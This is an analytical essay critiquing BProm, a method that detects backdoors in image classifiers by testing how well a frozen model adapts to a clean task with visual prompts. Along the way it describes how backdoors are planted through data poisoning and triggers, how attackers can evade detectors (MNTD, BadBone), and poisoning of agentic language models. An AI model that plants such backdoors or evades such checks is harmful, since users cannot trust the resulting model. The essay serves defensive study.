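# Detecting backdoors in pretrained models by how well they adapt to a clean task

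## What the test looks for and what it assumes about the attacker

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Training a good one takes many labelled pictures and a lot of computing, so many users pay a cloud service to do it or download a trained network from a public repository. They get the network's weights, which are a large file of numbers, or sometimes only a web service that classifies the pictures they send. Users can't tell from either one how the network will classify every possible picture.

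This leaves room for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the best-known demonstration in *BadNets*. They trained networks to recognise US traffic signs and planted a backdoor whose trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network labelled about 90% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

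A buyer usually accepts a network if it is accurate enough on a set of held-back labelled pictures. This check misses a backdoor because the pictures are all clean, so the trigger never appears. Guessing the trigger is not promising either, because it could be a small patch, a faint overlay on the whole picture or a slight warping of it. *NNoculation* (2020) also describes a backdoor that responds only to several triggers together. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes BProm, a test that doesn't require knowing the trigger. It measures how well the network adapts to a different, clean task.

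### The vocabulary of backdoors

Suppose an attacker can tamper with the training pictures of a classifier for German traffic signs. The attacker stamps a small white square in the bottom right corner of a few pictures and changes their labels to "speed limit 80". A network trained on the altered and unaltered pictures learns to read the signs, but it also learns to classify any sign with a white square in that corner as "speed limit 80". The square is the trigger, and "speed limit 80" is the target class, which the backdoored classifier assigns to inputs that carry the trigger.

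The poison rate of a backdoor attack is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. The attack success rate can be close to 100% even when the poison rate is very small. With a BadNets attack at a poison rate of 1%, Huang and colleagues obtained a German traffic-sign classifier with an attack success rate of 100%. Its accuracy on clean signs was 96.8%, against 97.6% for a clean network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they needed a poison rate of only 0.3%, or about 150 of the 50,000 training pictures, and accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

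The white square produces an all-to-one backdoor, because it sends every triggered input to a single class. An all-to-all backdoor sends each class to a different wrong class. Gu and colleagues built one for handwritten digits that made the network label each triggered digit as the next one up. This worked on more than 99% of triggered digits, and the network's average error on clean digits was, if anything, slightly lower than that of a network without the backdoor (0.48% against 0.50%). The Post-it backdoor is neither type, because it was meant to make the network mislabel only stop signs.

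### Judging the model before judging its inputs

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides backdoor detectors that work through queries alone into two kinds. A model-level detector determines whether a model is clean or backdoored. An input-level detector checks incoming pictures one at a time, like a firewall in front of a model already in use.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced TeCo, an input-level detector, in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. TeCo corrupts each incoming picture in 15 ways, such as adding noise, at five increasing levels of severity. For each type of corruption, it records the level at which the predicted label first changes. The researchers had noticed that in backdoored networks, an ordinary picture's label tends to change at roughly the same level whatever the corruption, while a triggered picture's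 label changes quickly under some types and persists under others. TeCo therefore flags a picture if the standard deviation of its recorded levels exceeds a threshold.

The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For an input-level detector it is the probability that a random triggered picture gets a higher score than a random clean one. For a model-level detector it is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean model:

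AUROC = P(score of a backdoored model > score of a clean model), with ties counting as one half.

An AUROC of 1 means that the detector ranks every pair correctly, and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a verdict on a model requires one, which leads to errors. In a model-level test, a false positive is a clean model that the test labels backdoored.

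Huang and colleagues ran TeCo and SCALE-UP, the input-level detector of Guo and colleagues, on backdoored models, then on clean ones. The attacks were BadNets (a patch), Blended (a faint overlay) and WaNet (a slight warping of the picture). The figures are AUROCs.

| Attack | TeCo, backdoored model | TeCo, clean model | SCALE-UP, backdoored model | SCALE-UP, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.8113 | 0.4509 | 0.7877 | 0.5103 |
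| Blended | 0.7259 | 0.3954 | 0.7694 | 0.4643 |
| WaNet | 0.9345 | 0.4406 | 0.7772 | 0.4246 |

On a clean model, both detectors perform at about chance level or somewhat worse. An experiment by Guo and colleagues explains why. SCALE-UP brightens a picture by multiplying all its pixel values, then checks whether the predicted label stays the same. In a backdoored network, triggered pictures keep their label but ordinary ones don't. In a clean network, confidence falls for both because the trigger is just another patch of pixels to it, so the test can't distinguish them.

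Liu and colleagues define TeCo's task for a model that already has a backdoor, so it would be unfair to call this a defect. They also report an AUROC of 0.911 for BadNets on CIFAR-10, higher than in the re-run, so the size of the drop probably depends on the set-up. But on a clean model, every alarm means the loss of a harmless picture, and the user cannot tell from the alarms that they are false. Huang and colleagues warn that a clean model may lose many legitimate inputs this way. That is plausible, but an AUROC alone cannot show it, since the number of alarms depends on the threshold. Even if the losses are few, they are a reason to check first whether the model has a backdoor, and to screen individual inputs only if it has one and must stay in service anyway.

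### Frozen models and visual prompts

BProm tests a suspect model by adapting it to a new task. The model's weights stay frozen, and only the input images change. The tester adds a visual prompt to them, which is a learned pattern of pixels, usually a border. The same pattern goes on every image and enables the frozen classifier to perform the new task.

The idea began as a way to misuse models. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection and made them count squares. They placed a small picture of one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the rest with a learned pattern. They read the first ten ImageNet classes as the numbers one to ten, so "ostrich", the tenth class, meant ten squares. All six networks counted correctly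 more than 97% of the time. The researchers worried that outsiders could use this method to steal computing time from a public service or turn an AI assistant into a spam bot.

*Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues, 2022) treats the same technique as an ordinary way to adapt a model. Its standard prompt is a 30-pixel-wide border on a 224 by 224 pixel image, which has 69,840 adjustable numbers. The term "visual prompting" has since become ambiguous. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates visual prompting, which changes pixels, from visual prompt tuning, which inserts learned values inside the network. Only visual prompting suits a tester who cannot access the model's internals, and the tester can learn such a prompt from queries alone.

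In symbols, the adapted model is

f_T(x) = O(f_S(V(x; θ))).

Here x is an image from the new task and θ stands for the pixel values of the prompt. V resizes the image and adds the prompt. f_S is the frozen model, which returns its confidence in each of its original classes, and O translates those classes into the classes of the new task. Learning the prompt means adjusting θ until f_T makes as few mistakes as possible on labelled examples of the new task. O can also have adjustable numbers, but Huang and colleagues don't adjust them in their experiments, so that only the prompt adapts the model to the new task. The prompted accuracy is the accuracy of f_T with the learned prompt.

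Why should this figure reveal anything about the frozen model? Elsayed and colleagues give a short argument that helps. Imagine a purely linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Feed it an image x together with a prompt θ, and its output is

v_x · x + v_θ · θ,

where v_x and v_θ are the weights on the two parts. The second term is the same for every image. The prompt can push the model towards one answer or another, but it cannot change how the model handles the image. A prompt can give a network a new task only through the network's nonlinear processing, where image and prompt interact, and training shapes that processing. When Elsayed and colleagues tried to make ImageNet networks read handwritten digits, all six trained networks reached about 95% or more. With random weights in place of the trained ones, five of the six stayed below 50%. The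 sixth reached 93%, so the dependence on training is strong but not uniform.

Low prompted accuracy does not by itself prove that a model has a backdoor, so the model has to be compared with similar models on the same task. The trained networks that counted squares almost perfectly had no planted backdoor, yet they reached only 59% to 69% when Elsayed and colleagues had them sort images into the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Bahng and colleagues found that ordinary vision models with a prompt were on average about 40 percentage points less accurate than the same models with a newly trained final layer.

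### The test and its threat model

The tester freezes the suspect model, chooses a clean labelled dataset for a different task, and learns a visual prompt that makes the frozen model perform that task as well as it can. If the model adapts clearly worse than comparable clean models do, the tester concludes that it contains a backdoor.

Huang and colleagues attribute the poor adaptation to what they call class subspace inconsistency, a mismatch between how a poisoned model divides its internal space and what a clean task needs. In BProm, a meta-classifier makes the final comparison. This second program learns from shadow models that the tester trains, some clean and some deliberately backdoored.

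Any such test depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and what the defender has to work with. In BProm's threat model, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally on clean inputs but assigns every triggered input to one target class (an all-to-one backdoor). The defender has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to the model and read its output confidences but cannot see its weights or training data. They also have two sets of clean images: a small sample from the suspect model's own task (the reserved data, D_S) and the labelled dataset for the new task (the external data, D_T).

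Some of these assumptions are stronger than they seem. Black-box access here means access to the full confidence vector, which has one number for each class. A service that returns only the winning label would be enough for TeCo or SCALE-UP, but not for this test. The defender must also know the suspect model's task and have a few clean examples of it.

BProm assumes a weaker attacker than the one a suspicious buyer has reason to fear. Gu and colleagues consider a dishonest trainer who can change anything about the training, and even set the weights by hand, as long as the finished network has the agreed design and passes the buyer's accuracy check. BProm's attacker can change only the training data. This assumption fits an honest supplier who trained on pictures from an unreliable source better than it fits a supplier who is the attacker.

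The tester also has to train the prompt themselves, on clean data. In *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) left the model clean and planted the backdoor in the prompt. They reached attack success rates above 99% by poisoning 5% of the CIFAR-10 data used to train the prompt. A prompt from a third party could therefore introduce its own backdoor into the test.

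The restriction to all-to-one backdoors may matter most. It excludes the Post-it attack on stop signs and the attack that turns each digit into the next. BProm acknowledges that its method struggles with all-to-all backdoors and suggests that this is because the attacker has more control over how such a backdoor distorts the model's internal space.

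## Why a backdoor might make a frozen model harder to adapt

A classifier turns each picture into a long list of numbers, which is a point in its feature space, and its last layer uses that point to pick a class. The points that lead to the same class form a region, which Huang and colleagues call a class subspace. They argue that an all-to-one backdoor makes the target class's region border on the regions of all the other classes. A visual prompt has to move each class of the new task into its own region of the frozen model's feature space. Clean datasets do not produce a class that borders on all the others, so a clean task fits the distorted layout badly. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch class subspace inconsistency and blame it for low prompted accuracy.

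### The shortcut into the target class

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, made the observation behind the claim about borders. A trigger works on any picture, so it opens a shortcut into the target class from everywhere else. Let δ(i→t) be the smallest change that makes a model assign every picture of class i to class t. If the model has a trigger T for class t, adding the trigger is one such change, so

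δ(i→t) ≤ |T| for every class i,

where |T| is the size of the trigger, for example the number of pixels it covers. Attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, while it usually takes a large change to push all pictures into an ordinary class. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the smallest such change for each class and suspect a backdoor if one class needs far less than the rest.

Huang and colleagues turn an observation about distances between pictures into a claim about shared borders in feature space, which is less well supported. Clean models also have patches that send any picture to one class. According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), *Neural Cleanse* works because those patches tend to be large and triggers small. Whether regions touch may not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones at all. ResNet18, the network in most of Huang and colleagues' experiments,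 ends with 512 features, and each class's score is a weighted sum of them. If the features can take any values and there are only ten classes, then for almost any set of weights, any two classes tie for first place at some points. Every class's region then touches every other, with or without a backdoor. However, a backdoor does change how close the target class's region comes to ordinary pictures.

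Wang and colleagues tested an earlier idea for finding backdoors, which was to check whether a model's ordinary mistakes lean towards one class. It consistently failed on their backdoored traffic-sign classifier, and they concluded that backdoors affect how networks classify clean pictures in unexpected ways that may differ from network to network. They made no claim about new tasks, but their finding is a reason to be cautious about any argument that relies on the same distortion appearing in every backdoored model.

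### Three classes in two dimensions

An example based on an illustration in *Neural Cleanse* shows when the distortion would matter. Suppose the feature space has only two coordinates, u for the ordinary content of a picture and v for the strength of the trigger. A clean model uses only u, and returns class A if u is below 1, B if u is between 1 and 2, and C if u is above 2. The backdoored model does the same while v is at most 0.5, but returns A whenever v is higher. The regions for A and C therefore touch in the backdoored model but not in the clean one. Clean pictures from the original task all have v = 0, so both models classify them identically.

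The new task has classes X, Y and Z, and the tester reads A as X, B as Y and C as Z. The new pictures lie at u = 3.5 for X, 4.5 for Y and 5.5 for Z. For simplicity, a prompt here moves all points by the same amount, although a real prompt also interacts with the picture inside the network. A shift of −3 in u moves the three classes to 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the clean model then classifies every picture correctly.

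The new pictures were not in the original training data, so they may also differ in v. If half of each class has v = 0 and the other half has v = 0.8, the clean model still reaches 100%. The backdoored model sends every picture with v = 0.8 to A, which is right only for X, so its accuracy drops to four sixths, or 67%.

However, the prompt can also move the points down. Shifting v by −0.5 puts them at −0.5 and 0.3, both below the threshold, and returns the backdoored model to 100%. The loss remains only if the prompt cannot lower v far enough. If it could lower v by at most 0.2, the upper half would stay in A and the best possible result would be 67%. If all the new pictures started at v = 0, the backdoor would make no difference.

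The same reasoning gives a limit that holds for real networks. Take the prompt that works best on the clean model and use it on the backdoored one. The backdoored model can do worse only on pictures that the two models label differently, and a prompt learned specially for it can only help. So

best accuracy of the backdoored model ≥ best accuracy of the clean model − d,

where d is the share of new pictures, with the clean model's best prompt on them, that the two models label differently. In the example d is one third, and the loss is one third with the restricted prompt and zero with the free one. A large drop therefore requires that many of the new pictures land where the two models disagree and that no prompt can steer around the problem. Two clean networks from separate training runs will also disagree on some unfamiliar pictures, so disagreement alone is no sign of a backdoor.

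### The bound from Voice2Series

Huang and colleagues support their argument with a theorem by Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021), in *Voice2Series*, who adapted frozen speech-command recognisers to classify time series such as electrocardiograms. The theorem measures error by risk, the average distance between the model's confidence vector and the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). It states that

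target risk ≤ source risk + 2√K · W₁(μ_T, μ_S).

The source risk is the model's risk on its original task, which has K classes. μ_S and μ_T are the distributions of the model's raw class scores on the original data and on the new data with the prompt. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The last term is the representation alignment loss.

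Huang and colleagues argue that a backdoor increases the alignment loss and that this leads to poor performance on the new task. The second claim does not follow, because a higher alignment loss only raises the theorem's upper bound on the error, which allows a larger error but does not cause one.

The bound is also too high to limit the risk. Confidences are never negative and add up to 1, so the risk cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41. For their best model, which had 35 classes, Yang and colleagues report a source loss of 0.17 and an average distance of 1.83. The bound is therefore 0.17 + 2 × √35 × 1.83, or about 21.8, some 15 times the largest possible risk. That model averaged 89% accuracy over 30 tasks. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, the distance would have to be below about 0.22 for the bound to fall below √2. Huang and colleagues do not report the distance for any model, clean or backdoored.

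More fundamentally, the alignment loss compares the two clouds as wholes and ignores where each class lies within them. In the earlier clean model with two coordinates, for example, the new pictures could lie at u = 2.5 for X, 1.5 for Y and 0.5 for Z, all with v = 0. The new cloud would then coincide with the original one, so the alignment loss would be zero without any prompt. But the model would classify only Y correctly, and no shift would get more than a third of the pictures right.

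The proof fails because it depends on a lemma that is false as stated. According to the lemma, the average distance between the model's outputs for two random items, one from each of two datasets, is at most 2√K times the Wasserstein distance between the datasets. If the two datasets are identical, the Wasserstein distance is zero, but two random items will often belong to different classes and get different outputs, so the average distance between outputs is greater than zero.

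Yang and colleagues' measurements support a link between alignment and adaptation better than their theorem does. Of the seven audio models they compared, the four with distances between 1.83 and 1.90 averaged 86% to 89% accuracy on the new tasks, and the three with distances between 4.7 and 5.3 averaged 60% to 67%. Across all seven, a smaller distance always went with higher accuracy. This fits the advice that *Model Reprogramming* (2022) takes from the bound, to look for a good source model and close alignment. But none of the seven had a planted backdoor, so differences of almost 30 percentage points can arise from the choice of model alone.

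*On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) gives a more useful result, an equation rather than a bound, for models that return only a label. Part of a prompted model's error on the new task is unavoidable for any classifier, and part comes from learning the prompt from limited examples. The equation splits the rest exactly into two terms. The first is information loss, which occurs when the old model gives the same label to pictures from different classes in the new task, so that no relabelling can separate them. The second comes from restrictions on how the tester may translate old labels into new ones.

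In the toy case with the restricted prompt, the backdoored model loses information because it mixes pictures of X, Y and Z in region A. In the case with the classes in reverse order, all of the error comes from the fixed translation, since reading C as X and A as Z would give 100% accuracy. Huang and colleagues also keep the translation fixed, so low prompted accuracy in their experiments could come from poorly matched labels, a badly learned prompt or information loss. Their argument about distorted regions is mainly about information loss, which they do not measure separately.

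### Prompted accuracy of backdoored models

The direct evidence is three sets of accuracy figures. Huang and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, then learned prompts that made them classify STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10.

Huang and colleagues varied the number of target classes in one experiment. The CIFAR-10 models reached a prompted accuracy of 0.3286 with one target class, 0.2427 with two and 0.2338 with three. The traffic-sign models reached 0.2711, 0.1988 and 0.1986. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that more target classes make the inconsistency worse. However, nearly all of the drop comes with the second target class, and the third lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on either dataset.

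They also varied the poison rate and trigger size for two attacks, Blended and Adap-Blend. Adap-Blend is a variant of Blended that leaves the correct labels on some of the triggered training pictures to make the attack harder to detect. The table gives the prompted accuracy on STL-10.

| Setting | CIFAR-10, Blended | CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | Traffic signs, Blended | Traffic signs, Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
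| Poison rate 5% | 0.5297 | 0.5233 | 0.2488 | 0.2368 |
| Poison rate 10% | 0.4772 | 0.4830 | 0.2328 | 0.2036 |
| Poison rate 20% | 0.3985 | 0.3358 | 0.2222 | 0.1705 |
| Trigger 4 × 4 pixels | 0.3830 | 0.3336 | 0.1783 | 0.1245 |
| Trigger 8 × 8 pixels | 0.3517 | 0.3250 | 0.1641 | 0.1183 |
| Trigger 16 × 16 pixels | 0.3172 | 0.3127 | 0.1571 | 0.1080 |

Accuracy falls at every step in every column. Some of the drops are small and there are no error bars, but such a regular pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Heavier poisoning and larger triggers seem to make these models harder to adapt.

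Huang and colleagues give no prompted accuracy for a clean model with the same design and training. Their figures therefore show a trend among poisoned models, but not the gap between poisoned and clean models that the test depends on. At a poison rate of 5%, BProm distinguished the CIFAR-10 Blended models from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.607, which hints that clean models may not adapt much better than the poisoned ones.

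The poison rates in the table are also much higher than the 0.3% to 1% of training pictures altered in most of the attacks Huang and colleagues used to evaluate their detector. Between poison rates of 5% and 20%, the CIFAR-10 Blended models lose about 0.9 percentage points of accuracy for each extra point of poison rate. If that linear trend continued down to zero, a poison rate of 0.3% would lower accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. Accuracy might instead drop sharply as soon as a model has a working backdoor, as we would expect from the argument about borders, but only a comparison with clean models could show this.

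The attack success rates make the border explanation look doubtful. On CIFAR-10, the Blended attack succeeded at least 99% of the time at all three poison rates. The shortcut into the target class was practically complete in each case, yet prompted accuracy fell by 13 percentage points. In the trigger-size experiment, by contrast, Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 trigger worked on only 1.6% of triggered pictures. That model had almost no usable backdoor, and its prompted accuracy was 0.3336. With a 16 × 16 trigger, the attack worked 96.3% of the time, and prompted accuracy was 0.3127, only about two percentage points lower.

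A simpler possible explanation is that tampering with many training pictures damages the features in general, whether or not the backdoor works. Wrong labels alone might be enough to cause this damage. If so, low prompted accuracy would be a sign of bad training data, and a model trained on carelessly labelled pictures could look much like a backdoored one.

Huang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which compresses long lists of numbers into a few coordinates, to plot 15 clean and 15 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, along with 40 shadow models, each as a point. After prompting, the clean and backdoored models form separate groups. This is evidence that prompting brings out some difference between them, but the difference need not be in accuracy. The groups could also separate if the backdoored models merely favoured their target class on unfamiliar pictures.

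### Other work on adapting poisoned models

Research on other attacks gives little reason to think a backdoor must make a model harder to adapt. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built backdoored image models that kept good accuracy when adapted to new tasks with a learned prompt, although they trained the models specifically to do so. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) also includes matching a clean model's accuracy after adaptation among the attacker's goals.

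*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) compares poisoned and clean language models. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them further in several stages. At every stage, the poisoned models were as capable on clean inputs as models trained the same way on unpoisoned data. That counts against the idea that poisoning generally makes a model worse for later use. It is weaker evidence about BProm, because further training changes the weights and could repair a distortion that would remain in a frozen model adapted with a prompt.

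Researchers could easily test whether backdoored models adapt worse because of the backdoor itself or only because of the wrong labels. They could train image classifiers of the same design on clean data, on data with a backdoor at poison rates from 0.3% upwards, and on data with the same share of wrong labels but no trigger. They would repeat each condition several times and compare the prompted accuracies. If the backdoored models adapted worse than the clean ones but the mislabelled models did not, the backdoor itself would be the likely cause. If both adapted equally badly, the wrong labels would be enough to explain the worse adaptation.

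## Choosing the reference data

In BProm, the tester trains the shadow models on the reserved data, D_S, and splits the external data, D_T, into training and test parts. The tester uses the training part to learn a prompt for each shadow model and for the suspect model. The tester then queries every prompted model with a few pictures from the test part, joins the confidence vectors into one list, and passes the list to the meta-classifier.

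The suspect model never receives a picture from D_S, so errors in D_S distort only the shadow models, while errors in D_T affect both the shadow models and the suspect model. If 2% of the labels in D_T are wrong, all the prompted accuracies probably drop a little and the comparison still holds. But if 2% of the pictures in D_S carry a trigger, the supposedly clean shadow models may have a backdoor too, and the meta-classifier then learns from mislabeled examples.

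| | Reserved data D_S | Training part of D_T | Queries from D_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Training shadow models | Learning prompts | Comparing prompted models |
| Distribution | Same as the suspect model's task | A different task | Same as the training part, but other pictures |
| Labels | Required | Required | Only for measuring accuracy |
| If poisoned | "Clean" shadow models may have a backdoor | The prompt may have a backdoor | The outputs may reflect a trigger |
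| Size with CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | 100, 500 or 1,000 | 5,000 available | A few of 8,000 available |
| Secret from the attacker | Preferably | Yes | Yes |

The tester must query every model with the same pictures in the same order. Huang and colleagues write that the tester draws a sample for each shadow model, but their pseudocode draws one sample for all of them. Only the pseudocode makes sense, because otherwise the same position in the list of queries would refer to different pictures for different models.

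Secrecy matters because an attacker can train a model to pass a test they know. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced MNTD, an older detector that also uses shadow models and a meta-classifier but no prompts, in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. They found that an attacker who knew the meta-classifier and the queries could always evade it by adding its score to the training objective. Knowing D_T could also help an attacker. Yang and colleagues built the BadBone models, which stay accurate with a prompt, using half of the new task's training pictures (25,000 for CIFAR-10). An attacker would probably guess STL-10 first, because it is the external dataset in most of BProm's experiments.

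### How much reserved data the test needs

Huang and colleagues tried reserving 1%, 5% and 10% of the test set from the suspect model's task. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 pictures in ten classes, so these percentages give 100, 500 and 1,000 pictures, or about 10, 50 and 100 per class. The German traffic-sign test set has 12,630 pictures in 43 classes, so 1% is only about three per class.

The AUROC was 1.000 at all three sizes, for both datasets and all seven attacks in the comparison. The F1 score, which depends on the actual verdicts, was less uniform. It is

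F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of backdoored models caught, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of backdoored models missed. On CIFAR-10, F1 was 1.000 throughout. On traffic signs, the F1 for the Blended attack fell from 1.000 with 10% of the test set to 0.965 with 5% and 0.782 with 1%.

An AUROC of 1.000 can occur with an F1 of 0.782 if every backdoored model scores above every clean one but the threshold is misplaced. With 30 clean and 30 backdoored models, as in the main experiment, that F1 would mean either about 17 false positives and no missed backdoors, or about 11 missed backdoors and no false positives. F1 is more relevant here because a tester with a single suspect model gets a verdict, not a ranking.

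The perfect scores also call for some caution. For the WaNet attack on traffic signs with 10% reserved data, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 in this comparison but 0.933 in their main results, although the set-up appears to be the same.

Shadow models trained on few pictures can evidently show what a backdoor does to the outputs, even if they are much less accurate than the suspect model. Xu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 shadow models on 1,000 pictures, as many as in BProm's largest reserved set. These models classified only 39% of test pictures correctly, against 61% for the models under inspection, yet MNTD reached AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.95 on two types of attack. However, Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 shadow models, while BProm typically uses 20.

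Huang and colleagues also report results with a single shadow model and no reserved data. For BadNets, F1 was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on traffic signs. If half the models are backdoored, labelling every model backdoored would give an F1 of 0.67, so this version adds little, especially on traffic signs.

The distribution of pictures across classes probably matters too, because a shadow model cannot learn a class it has never seen. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) found that the distribution of clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. Unlike BProm, their method searches training sets for poisoned pictures by comparing each picture with a small verified sample. A random 1% sample of traffic signs could miss some of the rarer signs, so it is safer to take the same number from each class.

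### Unequal numbers of classes

The suspect model's task and the new task don't need to have the same number of classes. BProm had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six attacks when the source task was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the new task was STL-10, which has ten. The earlier experiments already included a mismatch, because the traffic-sign models had 43 classes and the new task had ten, although Huang and colleagues describe those experiments as having matching classes.

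In all these cases the suspect model has at least as many classes as the new task. If it had fewer, its accuracy would be limited whether or not it had a backdoor. For example, if each old class is mapped to one new class, a ten-class model can give only ten different answers, so its accuracy on a task with 43 equally common classes could not exceed 10/43, or 23%.

### How unrelated the external data can be

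Huang and colleagues describe D_T as an unrelated clean dataset, but STL-10 is closely related to CIFAR-10. The two share nine of their ten classes (airplanes, birds, cars, cats, deer, dogs, horses, ships and trucks). The remaining class is frogs in CIFAR-10 and monkeys in STL-10.

The overlap could matter even more because the translation of labels is fixed. Presumably Huang and colleagues read the model's first output as the first new class, its second output as the second new class, and so on. Six classes have the same position in the standard order of both lists: airplane, cat, deer, dog, ship and truck. A CIFAR-10 model could then reach up to about 60% accuracy on STL-10 just by classifying images as it did before. The prompt would have to teach it only the other four classes, for example to output "automobile" for a photograph of a bird. All the prompted accuracies that Huang and colleagues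 report for poisoned CIFAR-10 models are below 60%, so they may mainly show how well the model's original skill carries over to slightly different photographs in a new frame, rather than how well it learns something new.

STL-10 is not entirely external to ImageNet models either, because its images come from ImageNet and some may have been in the suspect model's training data.

The traffic-sign models are a better test of unrelated data. With a prompt, some of them did barely better than guessing on STL-10, but BProm still had an average AUROC of 0.983. When Huang and colleagues replaced STL-10 with SVHN, a set of house-number photos, the average was 0.995 for CIFAR-10 models but 0.900 for traffic-sign models. The external data can therefore be quite unrelated, but the choice affects the result.

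### Close and distant datasets

If D_T were identical to the suspect model's original task, neither a clean model nor a backdoored one would need a prompt, and their accuracies would be almost the same. The test would be no better than the ordinary accuracy check that backdoors are designed to pass.

A very distant D_T causes a different problem. Any model can reach the level of guessing on a balanced task by always giving the same answer. If a_clean is the best prompted accuracy of a clean model and the new task has K_T equally common classes, then

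largest possible loss of accuracy = a_clean − 1/K_T.

If a clean traffic-sign model reached an accuracy of 0.30 on STL-10, for instance, a backdoor could lower that by at most 0.20 before it fell to chance, which is 0.10. If the clean model reached only 0.12, the drop could be at most 0.02. The meta-classifier could still find a difference in the confidence vectors, but low accuracy would no longer indicate a backdoor.

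Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, measured how another detector, TRODO, is affected by the distance between the external dataset it uses and the model's training data. TRODO makes small changes to unfamiliar pictures and checks how much more confident the model becomes, on the theory that a backdoored model's confidence is easier to raise. They tried four external datasets and measured the distance with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of the difference between two picture collections. The table gives TRODO's accuracy in telling clean from backdoored models, with the distance in brackets.

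| External dataset | CIFAR-10 models | Traffic-sign models | Handwritten-digit models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 78.7% (145) | 80.4% (156) | 94.6% (67) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 82.6% (92) | 84.3% (105) | 92.3% (118) |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 96.8% (76) | 95.2% (86) | 70.9% (134) |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 91.0% (72) | 96.6% (84) | 91.2% (108) |

No external dataset is best for every suspect model. Datasets closer to the suspect model's training data generally worked better, and STL-10 did best for CIFAR-10 models but worst for models of handwritten digits. The table is only indirect evidence about BProm, because TRODO uses the model's internals and no prompt. Mirzaei and colleagues also used each external dataset to set the detector's threshold, which may explain part of the differences.

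Similarity also doesn't determine how difficult a dataset is. In *AutoVP*, Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues (2023) adapted the same frozen model to 12 new tasks with visual prompts. Accuracy was 96.8% on one collection of satellite images (EuroSAT) and 40.8% on another (FMoW). A prompted accuracy of 41% is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and models have to be compared on the same D_T.

A tester can compare candidate datasets on shadow models before testing the suspect model. For each dataset, they would learn prompts for some clean and some backdoored shadow models, and drop the dataset if the clean models do little better than guessing. They would keep the remaining dataset that best separates the clean models from the backdoored ones, then check it on new shadow models, because the best of several candidates will look good partly by luck. The suspect model may still adapt differently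 from the shadow models because it has learned from far more data.

D_T also needs enough test pictures to measure prompted accuracy precisely. If that accuracy is around 40%, its standard error on 100 pictures is about 5 percentage points, which is as large as the drop Huang and colleagues saw when they doubled the poison rate of the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 10%. The error falls to about 1.5 points on 1,000 pictures and about 0.5 on all 8,000 STL-10 test pictures. But learning a prompt on a large training part takes time. In their work on backdoored prompts, Huang, Zhao and colleagues needed about 7 hours to learn a single prompt on CIFAR-10 and 11 hours on the larger SVHN.

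### When the source task is unknown or the data have shifted

BProm can be used only if we know what the suspect model classifies. This rules out many general-purpose image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features and leave the classification to whoever uses them. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that encoders trained on unlabelled pictures have no final classifier and no input labels. BProm then has no classes from which to draw D_S and no confidence vectors to compare.

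The tester could add a classifier to the encoder, train it on a known task and inspect the combination. This could work because, as Feng and colleagues note, the classifier can inherit the encoder's backdoor even if its own training data are clean. But the shadow models would also need encoders, some clean and some backdoored, and a few hundred pictures are not enough to train a comparable encoder. Feng and colleagues built a separate detector for this case, which works with little or no access to the original training data. Other encoder defences are more sensitive to the choice of data. According to *BackdoorIDS* (2026), DeDe's effectiveness depends heavily on how similar its auxiliary data are to the encoder's training data.

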